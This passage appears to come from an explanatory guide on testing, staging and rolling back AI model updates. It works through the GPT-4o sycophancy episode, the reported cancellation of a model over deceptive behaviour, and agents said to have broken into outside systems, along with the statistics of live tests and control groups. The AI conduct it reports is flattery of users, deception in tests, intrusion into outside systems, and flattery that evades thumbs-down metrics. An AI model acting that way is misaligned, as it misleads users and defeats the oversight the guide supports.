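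This is good evidence that OpenAI is now willing to stop a release because of a model's behaviour, since deception was one of the grounds it named in 2025. But GPT-6.1 Astra failed measured tests, whereas HH had passed its tests and the only evidence against it was people's impressions. Since HH, OpenAI has not publicly faced the harder choice of whether to release a model that passes its tests but gives people a bad impression. The company was also under heavy scrutiny in September 2026 because its agents had broken into outside systems, which may have made it easier to be cautious.

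Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to find the cause of the faults and keep the same base model for later versions. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, nearly two months after the cancelled release, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

The commercial pressure behind the April decision continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and that an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Outsiders can't see how much weight OpenAI now gives testers' impressions against a goal like that.

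### How many replies a live test needs

The invented assistant shows 95,000 replies a week and gets 285 thumbs-down, a rate of 0.30%. Its operator wants to know whether a candidate raises the rate to 0.36%, which would be a fifth more complaints. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates, each version must give roughly this many replies:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

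As in the earlier calculation for comparisons, 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance and 0.84 to 80% power. The test needs about 143,000 replies per version. If each version gets a tenth of the traffic, or 9,500 replies a week, the test takes 15 weeks. If each gets half, it takes three.

Meta typically gives each version 10% of its traffic for one week, which works with millions of users. For the invented assistant, the same test would reliably detect an increase in the thumbs-down rate only if the rate nearly doubled, from 0.30% to about 0.57%.

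The operator can shorten the test from 15 weeks to about nine by comparing the candidate's tenth of traffic with all the remaining traffic instead of another tenth, because a larger control group reduces random variation. But these figures assume that ratings are independent, and one dissatisfied user can give several thumbs-down. If each user receives ten replies during the test and the ratings on them correlate at 0.05, the operator needs 45% more replies, and the 15-week test takes nearly 22 weeks.

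The thumbs-down rate can also change because people rate replies more or less often. If a chattier candidate prompts more ratings of every kind, its thumbs-down rate will rise even if its replies are just as good. A flattering candidate may get fewer thumbs-down than an honest one, and collecting more ratings won't reveal the problem.

Checking directly for flattery requires far fewer replies. If 10% of the deployed model's replies flatter the user and the operator wants to detect a rise to 15%, people would have to judge about 680 random replies from each version. The assistant can produce that many in a day even if the candidate gets only a tenth of the traffic. For a small operator, reviewing replies this way during a live test is better than waiting months for enough thumbs-down ratings.

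### Deciding in advance when to stop

During a long test, people are tempted to check the results every week and stop as soon as they see a significant difference. Each check adds another opportunity for a difference to appear by chance. If two versions are equally good and the operator checks at the 5% level every week for 15 weeks, the operator has more than a 20% chance of declaring a difference at some point.

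The simplest rule is to fix the length of the test and decide only at the end. If the operator wants to look earlier, it can use a stricter threshold for each look. Under a rule that the statistician Stuart Pocock published in 1977, three equally spaced looks, each at a 2.2% significance level, keep the overall risk of a false result at 5%. A three-week test could end after the first or second week if the difference were large enough. The stricter threshold makes small differences harder to detect, so the operator should plan for more replies.

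The rule can require less evidence to stop a candidate than to release it, because stopping a harmless candidate by mistake causes some delay, while releasing a harmful one can hurt people. The operator might therefore stop the test early on weak signs of harm but release the candidate only after the full three weeks. A single confirmed reply that recommends a dangerous dose should end the test immediately, with no statistical test needed.

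The operator also has to decide in advance, in writing, what to do when the metrics and the testers' judgments conflict. OpenAI decided this after it had seen a favorable A/B result. An operator could instead commit beforehand that, if two experienced testers independently report the same troubling habit, it will hold the release until someone has built a test for that habit. Such a rule will sometimes delay a good update. For HH, it would probably have required a few days of writing prompts that invite flattery.

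### Releasing in stages

A staged release gives the candidate to a small share of users and increases the share only if nothing goes wrong. The operator should assign versions by user rather than by reply, so that nobody switches between versions within a conversation. Suppose one reply in 10,000 contains a dangerous fault that the behaviour tests missed.

| Share of users with the candidate | Replies in one week | Expected thumbs-down at the old rate | Chance that the fault occurs at least once |
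|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 3 | 9% |
| 10% | 9,500 | 29 | 61% |
| 50% | 47,500 | 143 | 99% |

At 1%, the operator can expect to notice only gross failures, such as empty replies or refusals to answer ordinary questions. The rare fault will probably appear in the larger stages, but somebody still has to find it among thousands of replies. The filter can help by setting aside every reply that mentions a dose for moderators to read first.

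Releasing an update in stages helps only if the stages last long enough for people to react. OpenAI's release of HH reached all users within about a day, before the complaints were clear, and the company then spent two days monitoring it. Releasing it to 10% of users for a week might have revealed the same complaints from far fewer people, though there might also have been too few complaints for anyone to notice.

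Monitoring should cover more than average ratings. The operator can track reply length, refusals, the share of drafts that the filter withholds, and thumbs-down ratings within each topic. It should also read complaints, because users of GPT-4o described the fault in plain words while the averages still looked good. Cursor's automatic tests before each release are useful for rapid updates, but they can't replace reading complaints.

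### Keeping some users on the old version

Most live tests compare a candidate with the version just before it, so each comparison may look harmless even if every update makes the assistant slightly worse. If each of five updates raised the thumbs-down rate by 0.02 percentage points, detecting the first rise, from 0.30% to 0.32%, would take about 1.2 million replies per version, far more than the invented assistant could collect for one test.

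A long-run control group solves this by leaving a few randomly chosen users on an old version for months. After the five updates, the rate is 0.40% for everyone else and still 0.30% in the control group. If the group contains 5% of users, the operator can detect the difference in about five weeks.

The control group can also reveal effects that build up slowly in each person. Someone may enjoy flattery for a week and tire of it after a month, or come to depend on the assistant for comfort. OpenAI admitted in its first statement that it hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A control group would have let it measure such changes, but not before a release it wanted to make that week.

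Users kept on the old weights as a control group miss the improvements that others get, so the operator should keep the group small and replace its members from time to time. Safety fixes have to reach them as well. If the old weights have a dangerous fault that no filter can contain, the operator has to end the comparison. The operator also has to count people who stop using the assistant, because the control group will look too good if its unhappy members drop out of the results.

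### Going back

To roll back quickly, the operator needs the old weights, system prompt, filter settings and tool software as one tested set, because the old model may behave badly with a prompt rewritten for the new one. Storing the weights is cheap, since a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Keeping enough servers ready to run the old model costs more, but without them a rollback can be slow. OpenAI took about a day to complete its rollback, to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

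A prompt change can reduce the harm in the meantime, as OpenAI's did that Sunday night. The GPT-5 system card notes that system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's replies less than further training does. The operator should therefore write a stopgap prompt and begin the rollback at the same time.

An operator also has to choose the right version to restore. OpenAI described the restored GPT-4o as more balanced, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was a March version, known as GG, that was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too flattering. The company kept GG because going further back would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. An operator can avoid this problem by running every new behaviour test on its stored versions too, so that it knows which are safe to restore.

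A poor choice can have serious consequences. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. The reports don't prove that the chatbot caused the crises. But the cases span several months and HH was live for only a few days, so it can't explain most of them, which is why removing the newest version may not be enough.

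After the operator restores the old weights, the withdrawn model's replies remain in users' conversations. Language models tend to imitate earlier turns, so the restored model may continue the flattery in those chats. The operator can start new conversations for affected users or leave those replies out of the text the model receives. If the withdrawn model gave dangerous advice, the operator should also contact the people who received it.

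The operator needs to store the ratings from those days separately, because many of the thumbs-up will be for flattering replies, and a reward model trained on them could bring the fault back in the next update. If the model version is stored with each label, the operator can exclude these ratings from training in one step and use some of the conversations to build the missing behaviour test.
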